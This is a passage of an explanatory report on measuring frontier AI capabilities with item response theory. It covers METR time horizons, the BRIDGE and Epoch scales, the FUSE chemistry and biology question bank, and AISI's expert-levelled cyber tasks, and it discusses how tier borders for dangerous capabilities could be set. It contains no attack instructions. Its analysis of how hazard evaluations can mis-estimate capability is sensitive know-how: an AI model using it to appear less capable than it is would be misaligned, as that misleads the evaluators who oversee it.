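| METR | 170 software tasks | At least half of the repeated runs succeed | All 14 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 GitHub problems | The corrected code passes the benchmark's tests | 6 |
| Cybench | Hacking challenges | The agent recovers the exact hidden string, or flag | 1 |
| MLE-bench | 38 machine-learning competitions | Three separate marks: a valid entry, an above-median score, a medal | 0 |
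| GDPval | Office work from 44 occupations | An AI judge gives at least 4 points out of 5 | 0 |

The rule for METR's repeated runs gives a model that succeeds three times out of six the same pass as one that succeeds all six times. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs of the same task usually agree, so the rule discards little information in most cases. But mixed results tend to come from tasks near the limit of a model's ability, where results are most informative.

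The majority rule also makes tasks seem to separate stronger models from weaker ones more sharply than they do. If six runs were independent and each had a 27% chance of success, the model would pass the task 20% of the time. With a 73% chance per run, it would pass 95% of the time. The recorded pass rate therefore rises faster with ability than the success rate of a single run, which raises the fitted discrimination. Liu and colleagues report a discrimination of 3.92 for METR's tasks, the highest of any benchmark, and the majority rule may account for part of it.

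MLE-bench has a different problem, which is that its tasks depend on one another. It uses past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate machine-learning model. Liu and colleagues treat each competition as three tasks, which are submitting a valid entry, scoring above the median and winning a medal. But a medal requires an above-median score, which in turn requires a valid entry, so only four of the eight combinations of passes and failures can occur. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of a valid entry, a 50% chance of an above-median score and a 20% chance of a medal. The three tasks would carry 0.16 + 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.57 units of information if they were independent Rasch items, but they carry only 0.31 as a single result with four possible grades. Treating them as independent makes the standard error about a quarter too small.

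The difficulties are still in a sensible order: most medals are estimated to take a human 4 to 64 hours, and valid entries generally take much less. The false precision would be a bigger problem for an evaluator deciding a tier. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer-science research tasks published in October, handles this better by including a "run effect" in its statistical model for how far each run falls above or below the agent's usual level. All the marks from one run share this effect, so a lucky run doesn't count as several separate successes.

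GDPval's tasks have no automatic scorer. Liu and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the judge and told it to give 4 points to work close to meeting the requirements. The judge had no expert answers to compare with, and Liu and colleagues call its scores at best a proxy for experts' preferences. Gemini 3 Pro was also one of the models under test, so it graded its own work. A judge that gives the wrong verdict one time in ten removes at least 36% of an item's information. A consistently lenient judge makes every GDPval task look easier, and no one could detect the error from the table of passes alone.

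GDPval's discrimination is only 1.10. Because information grows with the square of discrimination, a METR task near a model's level provides about 13 times as much information as a GDPval task. Some of that advantage comes from the majority rule, which combines several runs into one answer. Even so, an evaluator who replaces automatic scoring with an AI judge will probably need more tasks.

Cybench's flags show clearly whether an agent succeeded, but a failure may have little to do with ability. Liu and colleagues allowed 15 steps per attempt on Cybench, compared with up to 1,000 turns on the three benchmarks they ran with other software. They also acknowledge that some models may have refused requests on security grounds. A refusal would count as a failure in the fit and raise the challenge's estimated difficulty.

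### From difficulty to hours

With every task on one scale, Liu and colleagues fit a straight line to METR's tasks:

ln(human time) = slope × b + intercept

Each additional unit of difficulty, b, multiplies human time by about 2.26, so human time doubles about every 0.85 units and increases tenfold about every 2.8 units. The fitted line accounts for 81% of the variance in the logarithm of human time.

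An R² this high still leaves large errors for single tasks, because METR's times run from seconds to many hours. If the times had a standard deviation of four doublings, for example, the errors around the line would have a standard deviation of 1.7 doublings, or a factor of 3.3. About a third of tasks would then have times that differ from the prediction by more than that factor. These errors matter much less for the average of many tasks.

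The straight line is also doubtful in the range where many of the predictions fall. Most predicted times for SWE-bench Verified are between 1 minute and 1 hour, and Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch between about 2 and 30 minutes. The difficulty estimates for METR's longest tasks are weak too. They depend on very few passes, because the newest model with METR results in the table is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025.

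The line also converts a model's ability into a 50% horizon. Liu and colleagues put the best model's horizon at about two hours and estimate that the horizon has doubled about every six months, close to METR's original figure of about seven months. The agreement is encouraging, though both estimates use METR's tasks, times and early model results.

The gap can be wide for a single model. Liu and colleagues rank Claude Opus 4.5 above Gemini 3 Pro, but their two-hour figure for the best model is less than half of the 289 minutes METR measured for Opus 4.5 on its original suite. It is still within METR's interval, which starts at 110 minutes. Opus 4.5 had results only on SWE-bench Verified, where human annotators judged that 455 of the 500 tasks take less than an hour. Such tasks are too easy to measure a strong model's ability precisely. Any faulty tests that reject correct solutions would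 also lower its estimate, since the two-parameter formula attributes failures on easy tasks to low ability.

The horizon also depends on the success rate chosen. For the strongest models, the horizon at 80% success is 54 minutes on METR's tasks, 44 minutes on SWE-bench Verified, and about 1.1 hours on MLE-bench, but only 20 minutes on GDPval. These differences arise partly because pass rates rise slowly with ability when discrimination is low. A tier border defined by reliable success would therefore fall at a different number of hours for each kind of task.

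### How well the predicted times matched

Liu and colleagues could check their predictions against human times for two of the four benchmarks. For SWE-bench Verified, annotators had sorted the 500 tasks into four bands: 194 under 15 minutes, 261 from 15 minutes to an hour, 42 from one to four hours, and 3 above four hours. The median predicted time rises with each band, and Liu and colleagues report a substantially better match than two simpler methods gave.

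The two simpler methods are weak baselines. One measures a task's difficulty by the share of models that passed it, and it puts 38.6% of the tasks in the right time band. The other uses an AI model to estimate the time from the task's description, and Gemini 3 Pro gets 36.0% right. Putting all 500 tasks in the band from 15 minutes to an hour would get 52% right.

Both methods fail. The success-rate method puts almost every task below 15 minutes because it doesn't account for which models were tested. The models in METR's data include GPT-2, from 2019, while many of those tested on SWE-bench Verified are recent coding agents, so the same success rate means a harder task on SWE-bench Verified. Item response theory corrects for this difference, and the poor result without the correction is good evidence that the correction matters.

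Gemini 3 Pro, by contrast, put none of the 194 shortest tasks in the right band. This may be partly because its prompt included an instruction to lean towards higher estimates when uncertain. A prompt without that instruction would have made the comparison fairer.

BRIDGE probably underestimates how long SWE-bench Verified tasks take. Its predictions centre on 4 to 15 minutes, whereas the annotators' median task takes between 15 minutes and an hour. The predicted order of the tasks is therefore more trustworthy than the predicted times.

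For Cybench, BRIDGE compares its predictions with first-solve times, meaning how long the first successful competitors took in the original contests. The predictions have an R² of 0.45, and 92.3% of them are between half and twice the recorded time. That share is high for a moderate R², probably because most of the challenges compared took similar times. A guess near the average would then often be within a factor of two, even if it did little to distinguish harder challenges from easier ones.

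First-solve times also differ from METR's times because they come from the fastest competitors, while METR averages over everyone who succeeds, so the same challenge should take longer by METR's definition. If the predictions match first-solve times, hacking challenges may be easier for models than METR tasks that take people equally long, or the link between the benchmarks may be wrong. An evaluator who wanted to set a tier border at "eight hours of hacking" would need to know which explanation is right, but Cybench and METR's tasks directly share only one model, which is too few to tell.

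### Tasks that no model has solved

Before fitting the scale, Liu and colleagues removed every Cybench challenge that none of the models had solved. They had good statistical reasons. Under the Rasch formula, the probability that a group of models with abilities θ₁, θ₂ and so on all fail a task of difficulty b is

P(all fail) = ∏ 1 / (1 + exp(θⱼ − b))

where ∏ means that the terms for all the models are multiplied together. Every term gets closer to 1 as b rises, so a harder task always explains the failures better, and no finite difficulty fits best.

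Cybench had results from nine models. If all nine had an ability of 2, they would all fail a task of difficulty 3 about 6% of the time, a task of difficulty 4 about 32% of the time, one of difficulty 6 about 85% of the time, and one of difficulty 10 more than 99% of the time. Nine failures are fairly good evidence that the difficulty is above 3, but they barely distinguish 6 from 10, a gap that equals a factor of 26 in human time on BRIDGE's scale. A Bayesian fit, which combines the data with a starting assumption about how difficulties are spread, still gives a difficulty estimate for a task that all nine models failed, but the estimate's upper limit comes almost entirely from the assumption.

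This is the method's most serious limit for early warning. Challenges suited to the next tier can join the scale only after some model has solved them, and by then the model that the tier was meant to warn about may already exist. Even after the first success, a challenge's difficulty remains uncertain, because one success among nine attempts could be luck. Excluding unsolved challenges also means that the check against first-solve times covers only challenges that current models can solve.

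An evaluator therefore needs other evidence about the hardest tasks. The most direct is how long people take to finish a task, provided that they can finish it and that the relation between time and difficulty still holds beyond the range of solved tasks. *FrontierCS 2* uses the margin between a run's score and that of a human reference solution, so a failed run that scores close to the reference counts for more than one that scores far below it. This works only for tasks on which a failed run can still earn a meaningful score.

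Estimates from task descriptions could also help, although they did poorly on SWE-bench Verified. On Cybench, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 got the general order of the challenges right but consistently overestimated the times. An evaluator could measure the overestimate on solved challenges and correct for it on unsolved ones. This would be an extrapolation, but it could at least distinguish a task just beyond today's models from one far beyond them.

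### The Epoch Capabilities Index

BRIDGE needs the result of every task, which many benchmark developers don't publish. Averages are much easier to find, and a method from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, works with those instead. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, treat each benchmark as a single item:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

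Here C is the model's capability, and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. The formula has the same shape as the two-parameter one, but it gives an average score instead of the probability of a pass.

Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They excluded models with scores on fewer than four benchmarks so that enough models linked each benchmark to the others. They then fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes by minimizing the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, which takes a few seconds. To fix the scale, they gave WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

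Epoch AI can place weak and strong models on one scale even if they have never taken the same test. Weak models score close to zero on hard benchmarks and strong ones close to 100% on easy benchmarks, but benchmarks of intermediate difficulty connect the two groups. The regularly updated version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. As with BRIDGE, the scale can be expressed in human time. Across the models that METR had tested, Ho and colleagues found an R² of 0.85 between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon. They based this conversion on models, whereas Liu and colleagues based theirs on individual tasks.

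How much resolution averaging loses depends on what an evaluator wants to know. Under the Rasch formula, the number of items a model passes in a fixed set contains all the information its answers give about its ability, so averaging need not make the ability estimate much worse. But an average hides the difficulty of each task, so an evaluator cannot tell which tasks lie near a tier border, find a gap between them or choose the next task for an adaptive test. Averaging also weights benchmarks somewhat arbitrarily. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence without adding any answers.

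How finely a benchmark separates models depends on its slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on Epoch's index, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

| Capability on the index | Expected WeirdML score (slope 0.08) | Expected ARC-AGI score (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
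| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

To rise from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, a model needs to gain about 35 points on the common scale, compared with only 13 for the same rise on ARC-AGI. If a tier border lay at 145, ARC-AGI would better show which side a model was on, provided that scores on the two benchmarks were equally noisy. ARC-AGI would show very little about a model at 120 or 170, while WeirdML covers a wider range but separates models less finely.

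New benchmarks cause a milder version of the problem with unsolved tasks, because even an average score of 3% shows that some tasks are within reach, which a failure on a single task cannot show. But when few models do well on a benchmark, most scores lie on the flat part of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their method then overestimates the benchmark's difficulty. This error is dangerous for an early-warning tier because it makes the benchmark seem further out of reach than it is. The current index guards against a similar problem with models by including only those with at least four scores between 10% and 90%. A very strong new model could be excluded under this rule because it scores above 90% on most of the benchmarks.

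A single capability score is also a poor guide to specialised danger. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may score low on the index despite being very capable in their own field. Only one of Ho and colleagues' 38 benchmarks, Cybench, is devoted to hacking, so a model trained specifically for cyberattacks could get much better at them with little change in its overall score. General models also have uneven abilities. Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test of recognising places from images. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a LessWrong forum post, tries to capture such differences by giving each model four abilities instead of one.

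Epoch AI publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics. A similar index for hacking or biology would need several benchmarks, with enough models in common to link them. Developers could add their own unpublished tests, but these would also need models in common with the other benchmarks. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of third-party notes, Anthropic has built an internal version of the index with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. Too few results link these benchmarks to the public data for the internal scores to be compared directly with Epoch AI's.

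## Chemistry and biology questions: the FUSE item bank

A general capability index can miss progress in one dangerous field, so an evaluator may prefer a scale built from questions in that field. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built such a scale for chemistry and biology. They gave 3,773 four-choice questions to twelve commercial models, released between March 2023 and August 2026, and used item response theory to estimate how much each model knows. *FUSE* also rates how well models resist misuse and how harmful their answers are, using other methods.

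The questions took little work to collect and mark. Jin and colleagues drew 1,938 biology and 1,835 chemistry questions from two existing benchmarks, SciKnowEval and GPQA, and from a set of Chinese college-entrance questions, and a program can mark the answers. FUSE has far more items than METR's suite, so it shows what limits a scale when items are plentiful but models are few.

### A floor for guessing

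A model that knows nothing about a four-choice question still picks the right option a quarter of the time. Under the Rasch formula, a weak model's pass rate falls towards zero, so an analyst who used it would mistake lucky answers for ability. FUSE adds a lower limit, c, known as the guessing parameter:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Jin and colleagues fix the guessing parameter c at 0.25 for every question. When an AI model's ability equals a question's difficulty, it has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly instead of 50%, as if it knew the answer half the time and guessed correctly on a quarter of the rest.

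A single fixed floor is a simplification, but a sensible one with twelve models. A weak model will do worse than chance on a question with one tempting wrong option, and better than chance if two of the options are absurd. But estimating a separate floor for each question requires many answers from weak models, and the estimates are usually imprecise, as Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*.

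Guessing makes every answer less informative, especially on hard questions. When a question's difficulty matches the model's ability, a four-choice question provides 0.15 units of information, compared with 0.25 for a Rasch item. A four-choice question that is 2 logits too easy provides 0.076 units, but one that is 2 logits too hard provides only 0.028, because a correct answer to a hard question may well be luck. Without guessing, both would provide 0.105. Reaching a standard error of half a logit takes about 26 well-placed four-choice questions, compared with 16 Rasch items. This is awkward for an early-warning tier because the questions that lose the most information are those just beyond the ability of today's models.

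### Difficulties from twelve models

Jin and colleagues calculate a question's difficulty from its pooled pass rate, p, which is the share of the twelve models that answered it correctly:

b = ln((1 − p) / (p − 0.25))

This is the previous formula solved for b, with θ set to 0. In effect, the rule treats the twelve models as twelve attempts by one model of average ability. Jin and colleagues then hold the difficulties fixed, find the ability for each model that makes its answers most probable, and shift all the abilities so they average zero.

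The FUSE item bank sets every discrimination, or slope, to 1 because twelve models are too few to estimate 3,773 separate slopes. Each question has only twelve answers, so estimating a slope as well as a difficulty would leave six answers per estimated value. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), a two-parameter fit to 15 models did not converge, even with a penalty on extreme slopes, and its difficulties ranged from −31.9 to 25.2. The paper cites a usual minimum of 200 test-takers for a stable fit. The drawback of equal slopes is that a badly worded question counts as much as a good one.

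Running the same models again would not solve the problem. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that repeated queries may reduce the noise in one model's answers but don't add test-takers. Closely related models may also add less information than unrelated ones. In *RIDE* (2025), difficulties fitted to 11 models from the Qwen family correlated at 0.28 with human difficulty ratings, compared with 0.34 for difficulties fitted to 35 models. Eleven of FUSE's twelve models come from three families (Claude, GPT and DeepSeek).

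Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, studied the problem more generally by simulating answers under 18,000 conditions based on six benchmarks. The estimation methods that can handle large benchmarks gave unreliable item estimates and rankings when there were few models or their abilities were not normally distributed. FUSE's rule avoids some of these problems because it estimates so little, but it cannot make up for the lack of evidence about a question that most of the panel failed.

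### The hardest questions

The rule is undefined when three or fewer of the twelve models answer correctly, because it divides by zero at p = 0.25 and takes the logarithm of a negative number below that. Jin and colleagues therefore raise pass rates below 0.251 to 0.251. They also lower rates above 0.999 to 0.999. The difficulties in the following table are calculations from their rule, not figures they report.

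| Models correct, out of 12 | Pass rate used | Difficulty (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 99.9% (clipped) | −6.62 |
| 11 | 91.7% | −2.08 |
| 9 | 75.0% | −0.69 |
| 6 | 50.0% | 0.69 |
| 5 | 41.7% | 1.25 |
| 4 | 33.3% | 2.08 |
| 0 to 3 | 25.1% (clipped) | 6.62 |

One fewer correct answer raises a question's difficulty from 1.25 to 2.08, and one fewer again raises it to 6.62. The 6.62 comes entirely from the choice to clip at 25.1%. If Jin and colleagues had clipped at 26%, the hardest questions would have a difficulty of 4.30, and at 25.01%, 8.92. No question can have a difficulty between 2.08 and 6.62, so a tier border at 4 would fall in a range with no items.

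Luck also strongly affects which side of the gap a question falls on. If no model knew the answer to a question and all twelve guessed, four or more would be right 35% of the time, and the rule would then give the question a difficulty of 2.08 or less. Conversely, if twelve average models faced a question with a true difficulty of 2.08, three or fewer would be right 39% of the time, and the rule would then give it a difficulty of 6.62.

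Extra questions would not fill the gap, since the same twelve models would calibrate them. Extra models of similar ability would help only a little. Pass rates of 26% and 30% correspond to difficulties of 4.30 and 2.64, but even with 100 models, the standard error of a pass rate in this range exceeds the four-point difference between them. Only models that can answer the hard questions would show which are harder. BRIDGE had the same problem with unsolved hacking challenges. Guessing makes it worse, because even a correct answer is weak evidence that a model can solve the problem.

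Clipping also hides the difference between questions that models answer at chance level and questions that every model gets wrong. Guessing would produce three correct answers out of twelve on average, and none only about 3% of the time. When every model is wrong, they may all be choosing the same tempting option, or the answer key may be wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used the answers of 114 models to look for mislabelled items in several benchmarks, including part of GPQA, one of FUSE's sources. Checking the zero-scoring questions in FUSE would probably improve the scale with less expert work than writing new ones.

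Fei and colleagues get more information from each question by recording which wrong option a model favours. A model split between two plausible answers probably has more knowledge than one that picks an absurd answer. They use a nominal response model, a form of item response theory that gives each option its own curve, and add terms for a model's confidence and its bias towards certain answer positions. Across 189 models and 31,554 questions, including the choice of wrong option roughly doubled the information per question. The method gave usable item estimates from as few as five models, while ordinary pass-or-fail fits became unstable with small groups of models.

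This method is promising for a bank like FUSE's, but it needs the probability that a model assigns to each option, and some commercial providers reveal only part of this information. Fei and colleagues also turned off step-by-step reasoning, so their estimates may not apply to a model that works through a chemistry problem before answering.

### Abilities beside raw accuracy

Jin and colleagues estimate separate abilities for biology and chemistry. Seven of the twelve models show the range:

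| Model | Biology, ability (logits) | Biology, correct | Chemistry, ability (logits) | Chemistry, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | −2.05 | 66.6% | −4.09 | 44.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −1.22 | 72.1% | −1.20 | 62.7% |
| GPT-4o | −1.77 | 68.9% | −0.45 | 67.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −0.37 | 78.4% | 1.11 | 78.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.82 | 84.6% | 0.45 | 74.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.04 | 86.5% | 0.83 | 77.5% |
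| GPT-5.5 | 1.59 | 88.2% | 1.21 | 79.5% |

The widest spread is in chemistry, where GPT-5.5 is 5.3 logits above GPT-3.5-Turbo. If all the questions had been equally hard, their scores of 79.5% and 44.0% would put them only about 2.1 logits apart. The mixture of easy and hard questions accounts for much of the extra distance, but clipping may account for some of it. The rule places no questions between −6.62 and −2.08, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's ability of −4.09 falls in that gap unless the final shift of the scale was large. If it does fall there, its distance from the other models depends partly on where Jin and colleagues clipped the easiest questions.

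The standard errors range from 0.09 to 0.16 logits, which is precise for this field but may not be precise enough to assign a model to a tier. In chemistry, the 95% interval is 0.99 to 1.43 for GPT-5.5 and 0.89 to 1.33 for Claude Opus 4.8, so a tier border at 1.0 would leave both models' tiers undecided after 1,835 questions each. Halving the standard error would take about 7,300 questions of the same mixture, or fewer if their difficulty were closer to the models' ability.

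Jin and colleagues checked how much the ability estimates depend on the uncertain difficulty estimates. Leaving one model out of the calibration barely changed the ranking, and sampling error in the pass rates typically added only 0.03 to 0.04 logits of uncertainty. Errors average out over nearly 2,000 questions, but the difficulty estimate for any single question is still very rough. By the usual approximation, the standard error is about 0.9 logits for a question that six models passed and 1.8 for one that four passed. An adaptive test that picked 25 hard questions from the bank would average out much less of this error.

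Jin and colleagues did not look for duplicate questions within the bank, and any near-copies would make the published standard errors too small. Dependence between questions is common in AI benchmarks. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and found evidence that the leaderboard's questions depend on one another even after accounting for ability.

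Claude Opus 4.8's ability is 1.2 logits above Claude Opus 4.5's in chemistry but 1.1 logits below it in biology. FUSE counts an empty or unreadable reply as wrong, so refusals in biology could explain the drop. OpenAI's rule of counting refusals as successes is safer for a tier decision.

### Renewing the bank

FUSE's questions come from public sources, and models may have seen them in training, so an evaluator will eventually want to replace them. But a new calibration will have its own zero point, because FUSE measures difficulty relative to the average model on the panel. If the new panel is stronger, every question will look easier.

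Shared items, called anchors, can correct for this. BRIDGE links its benchmarks through models tested on both, while FUSE's procedure keeps a fixed set of old questions in the new bank. Suppose six of the twelve original models passed an anchor, which gives it a difficulty of 0.69. If nine of twelve newer models pass it, its new difficulty is −0.69. If the other anchors' difficulties shift by similar amounts, the evaluator adds about 1.39 to every new difficulty and ability, which puts old and new models back on the same scale.

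One anchor is far too few. With independent errors of 0.9 logits in each calibration, a shift estimated from a single anchor has a standard error of about 1.2 logits. Fifty anchors reduce it to 0.17, which is still larger than the standard error of a typical ability estimate in FUSE. The anchors also need to span the right range of difficulty. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026), which attaches new items to a set of Rasch-calibrated anchors, warns that the anchors locate a model poorly if it falls outside the range of the panel used to calibrate them. A panel much stronger than the original twelve would pass nearly all of FUSE's well-measured anchors, and the clipped anchors could not help estimate the shift.

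Jin and colleagues haven't yet renewed the item bank, so they have tested their linking procedure only on synthetic data with two rounds of testing. Such a test can show whether the procedure recovers a known shift under the simulation's assumptions, but not whether real questions keep their difficulty from one generation of models to the next.

Anchor questions can become easier for new models if they leak into training data. Suppose the new models are truly 1 logit more able, but half the anchors have leaked and look a further 2 logits easier. The anchors then look 2 logits easier on average, instead of 1. The evaluator adds the extra logit to every new model's ability and to the difficulty of every new question, including questions that never leaked. If the cut score is fixed on the old scale, new models would reach the tier too early.

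Drift in the other direction is more dangerous. If a developer trains its models to refuse questions about weapons, and the anchors trigger more refusals than the new questions do, the anchors look harder and the new models end up too low on the scale. Choosing all the anchors from the most hazardous questions would therefore be unwise.

Evaluators can look for drifting items with differential item functioning, a method from educational testing. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) applies it to translated questions. The study puts both versions on one scale, using as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varies least between languages. It then tests whether each remaining item has shifted by more than chance would explain, and adjusts for the number of tests because one in twenty stable items would otherwise be flagged.

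The same method could compare old and new models instead of languages, but FUSE's panel is too small to make it sensitive. With twelve models in each calibration, a medium-difficulty question would have to shift by about 2.4 logits for a single test to detect it, and by more after the adjustment. An evaluator could therefore miss a leak that shifted half the anchors by 2 logits. Keeping some anchors unpublished is a better defence, though it means paying experts to write them. Jin and colleagues did not check whether any of their questions had appeared in training data, and they say a study cannot measure this itself.

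### Mostly ordinary science

Most of the bank has no direct connection with weapons. Jin and colleagues class 304 of the 3,773 questions as hazard-specific, and only 138 are at the more specific levels, "enabling" and "direct". The other 3,469 questions test prerequisite science. Jin and colleagues argue that a non-expert attacker lacks this knowledge, which is a fair reason to include it. But including it makes a model's score depend mainly on how much ordinary chemistry and biology it knows.

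To check whether this matters, they ranked the models on the 304 hazard-specific questions alone. This ranking correlated at 0.93 with the ranking from the full bank, although accuracy was 3.8 percentage points lower on average. DeepSeek-V4-Pro replaced GPT-5.5 at the top, but the difference was well within the error. Chemistry accounts for 265 of the 304 questions, so the check provides very little evidence about biology.

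The three weakest models also inflate the agreement, because they come last on every version of the test. Among the other nine, the correlation calculated from FUSE's published percentages is about 0.82 on the 304 questions and 0.60 on the 138. Kimi K3 ranks second on the full bank but sixth on the 138. Some of this is noise, but the strongest models are the ones an evaluator has to sort into tiers.

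A change in hazardous knowledge alone would barely affect the full-bank score. If a model improved by 20 percentage points on the 138 most specific questions and stayed the same on the rest, its overall score would rise by 0.7 points, about one standard error. Developers who filter dangerous material out of training data could likewise lower a model's accuracy on these questions with little effect on its overall score.

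Multiple-choice questions are also limited because recognising an answer is easier than producing it. Jin and colleagues therefore treat their scale as an upper bound on what a model could recall without answer options.

### More than one ability

*BenchMIRT*, released on 1 September 2026 by Ai2, a research institute that also builds open models, tests whether safety benchmarks measure what their names suggest. It analyses the results of 100 models on 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 questions. One of these benchmarks is WMDP, a set of questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

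BenchMIRT uses multidimensional item response theory, in which each model has several abilities and each question has a slope for each of them. With two abilities, the formula is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)))

where d sets how hard the question is overall. Let θ₁ be general reasoning and θ₂ hazardous knowledge. A generalist has abilities of 2 and 0, and a specialist 0 and 2. If both slopes are 1 and d is 2, each model passes half the time and the question can't tell them apart. A question with slopes of 0.2 and 1.5, and a d of 1.5, separates them clearly: the generalist passes 25% of the time and the specialist 82%.

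Ai2 ran the method without specifying what each benchmark was meant to measure. The method produced two main dimensions, which Ai2 identifies as general reasoning and safety. WMDP scores were more strongly associated with general reasoning than with safety. Models that reason better tend to score worse on WMDP because Ai2's version gives higher scores for withholding or not knowing the dangerous answer.

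This supports the suspicion about FUSE's bank, which contains far more ordinary science than WMDP. It doesn't prove that hazardous knowledge and general reasoning are the same ability. Developers trained most of these models on similar broad data, so the two would rise together even if they were separate. A model trained on filtered data, or one specialised in virology, could be strong in one and weaker in the other. Ai2 also warns that a different mix of benchmarks could reveal other dimensions.

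Briggs explains in *An Introduction to Multidimensional IRT with mirt* that assuming a single ability when there are several can distort item estimates, scores and especially conclusions about growth, which is what a tier system tracks. But fitting more dimensions doesn't reveal what they represent. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of the safety benchmark HarmBench, found that one dimension was too few but could not identify the others from the exploratory fit. Multidimensional fits also need more models, and FUSE doesn't have enough to estimate even one slope per question.

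For now, it would take less work to report results on the hazard-specific questions separately and check whether a model does better or worse on them than its general score predicts. That would require more of these questions, particularly in biology, where FUSE has only 39. Experts would have to write and review the new ones, which would cancel most of the savings from borrowing public questions.

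### Ability as a theory

Even if every question in the bank were hazardous, it would still be unclear what an ability estimate means. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, argue that every evaluation score assumes a theory of capability, and that evaluators should state theirs. Average accuracy belongs to classical test theory, which treats a score as a true value plus random error and counts all questions equally. In item response theory, ability (θ) is a hidden quantity defined by a formula. Two models with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates if they fail different questions, so θ is not a more precise version of the percentage correct.

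In FUSE, the percentage of correct answers and estimated ability can differ substantially, but within each field they rank the models almost identically. In biology, only two pairs of adjacent models swap places. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 answers 84.7% correctly and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 84.6%, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a slightly higher ability.

Ability scores are not directly comparable between biology and chemistry because FUSE's rule places an average model near zero in each field. Claude Opus 4 answered 78.2% of the biology questions and 75.7% of the chemistry questions correctly, but its ability is −0.29 in biology and 0.56 in chemistry. The biology questions were easier for the panel, so Opus 4 is below the panel's average in biology and above it in chemistry. Eleven of the twelve models have higher accuracy in biology, but only eight have higher ability there. A different panel could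 change these abilities without any change in what Opus 4 knows. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, makes the general point that the choice of items defines what a test measures and the choice of models shapes its scale.

Users of item response theory can fairly reply that averaging also rests on a theory, as Jo and Wilson say, and that this theory usually goes unstated. When all models take the same questions, using the percentage correct loses little information, because under the Rasch formula the total score contains everything the answers reveal about a model's ability. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* gives this property as one reason for the formula's special status. Fei and colleagues compared model rankings with people's preferences on a public leaderboard and found a correlation of 0.866 whether they ranked the models by raw accuracy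 or by Rasch ability.

θ has an advantage over a simple average when models take different questions, as they do in an adaptive test or after a bank is renewed. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) simulated small evaluations with missing results. Rankings by simple average were unreliable when results were sparse and items differed widely in difficulty, while item response theory recovered the true order. The simulated data came from the two-parameter formula, which favours item response theory, but averages can mislead whenever some models happen to take easier questions.

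Unlike a percentage score alone, the formula also makes predictions that can be tested. It gives the probability that each model will answer each question correctly, and an evaluator can compare these probabilities with answers that were not used to fit the formula.

The reply is weaker against Jo and Wilson's other objection, that AI models' errors are often systematic. Rewording a question, changing a setting or adding context can shift a model's performance in a consistent direction. Since each question usually has only one wording, the fit cannot separate the effect of wording from the subject's difficulty. Adding more questions in the same style would not reveal the problem. An evaluator could measure the effect by testing several wordings of the questions nearest a tier border, which would be much cheaper than commissioning new questions.

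## Cyber tasks: levels set by experts and credit for partial progress

Hacking tasks are scarcer than the ready-made questions in FUSE's bank because a specialist has to build a working target for each one. Specialists also usually judge a task's difficulty before any model has tried it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that often tests frontier models before release, sorts its tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. Each level is therefore easy to interpret without any calibration, but the order of difficulty may be different for models.

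### Four levels of experience

AISI's narrow cyber tasks each test a specific skill, such as reverse engineering or cryptography, on a self-contained target. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, describes four levels and gives task counts for the 70 tasks, out of 96, that AISI uses for comparisons over time.

The success rates below are for Claude Mythos Preview in April. The expert figure comes from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, and the others from The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. The token limit is the most text a model can read and write during one attempt, which limits how long it can work.

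| Level | Experience a person would need | Tasks in the set of 70 | Mythos Preview's success rate | Token limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little security experience | 18 | About 95% | 2.5 million |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years | 25 | About 85% | 2.5 million |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 | About 93% | 50 million |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 | 73% | 50 million |

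Mythos Preview did better on practitioner tasks than on apprentice tasks, probably because it had 20 times as many tokens for the practitioner tasks. An evaluator therefore can't treat the four rates as points on one curve.

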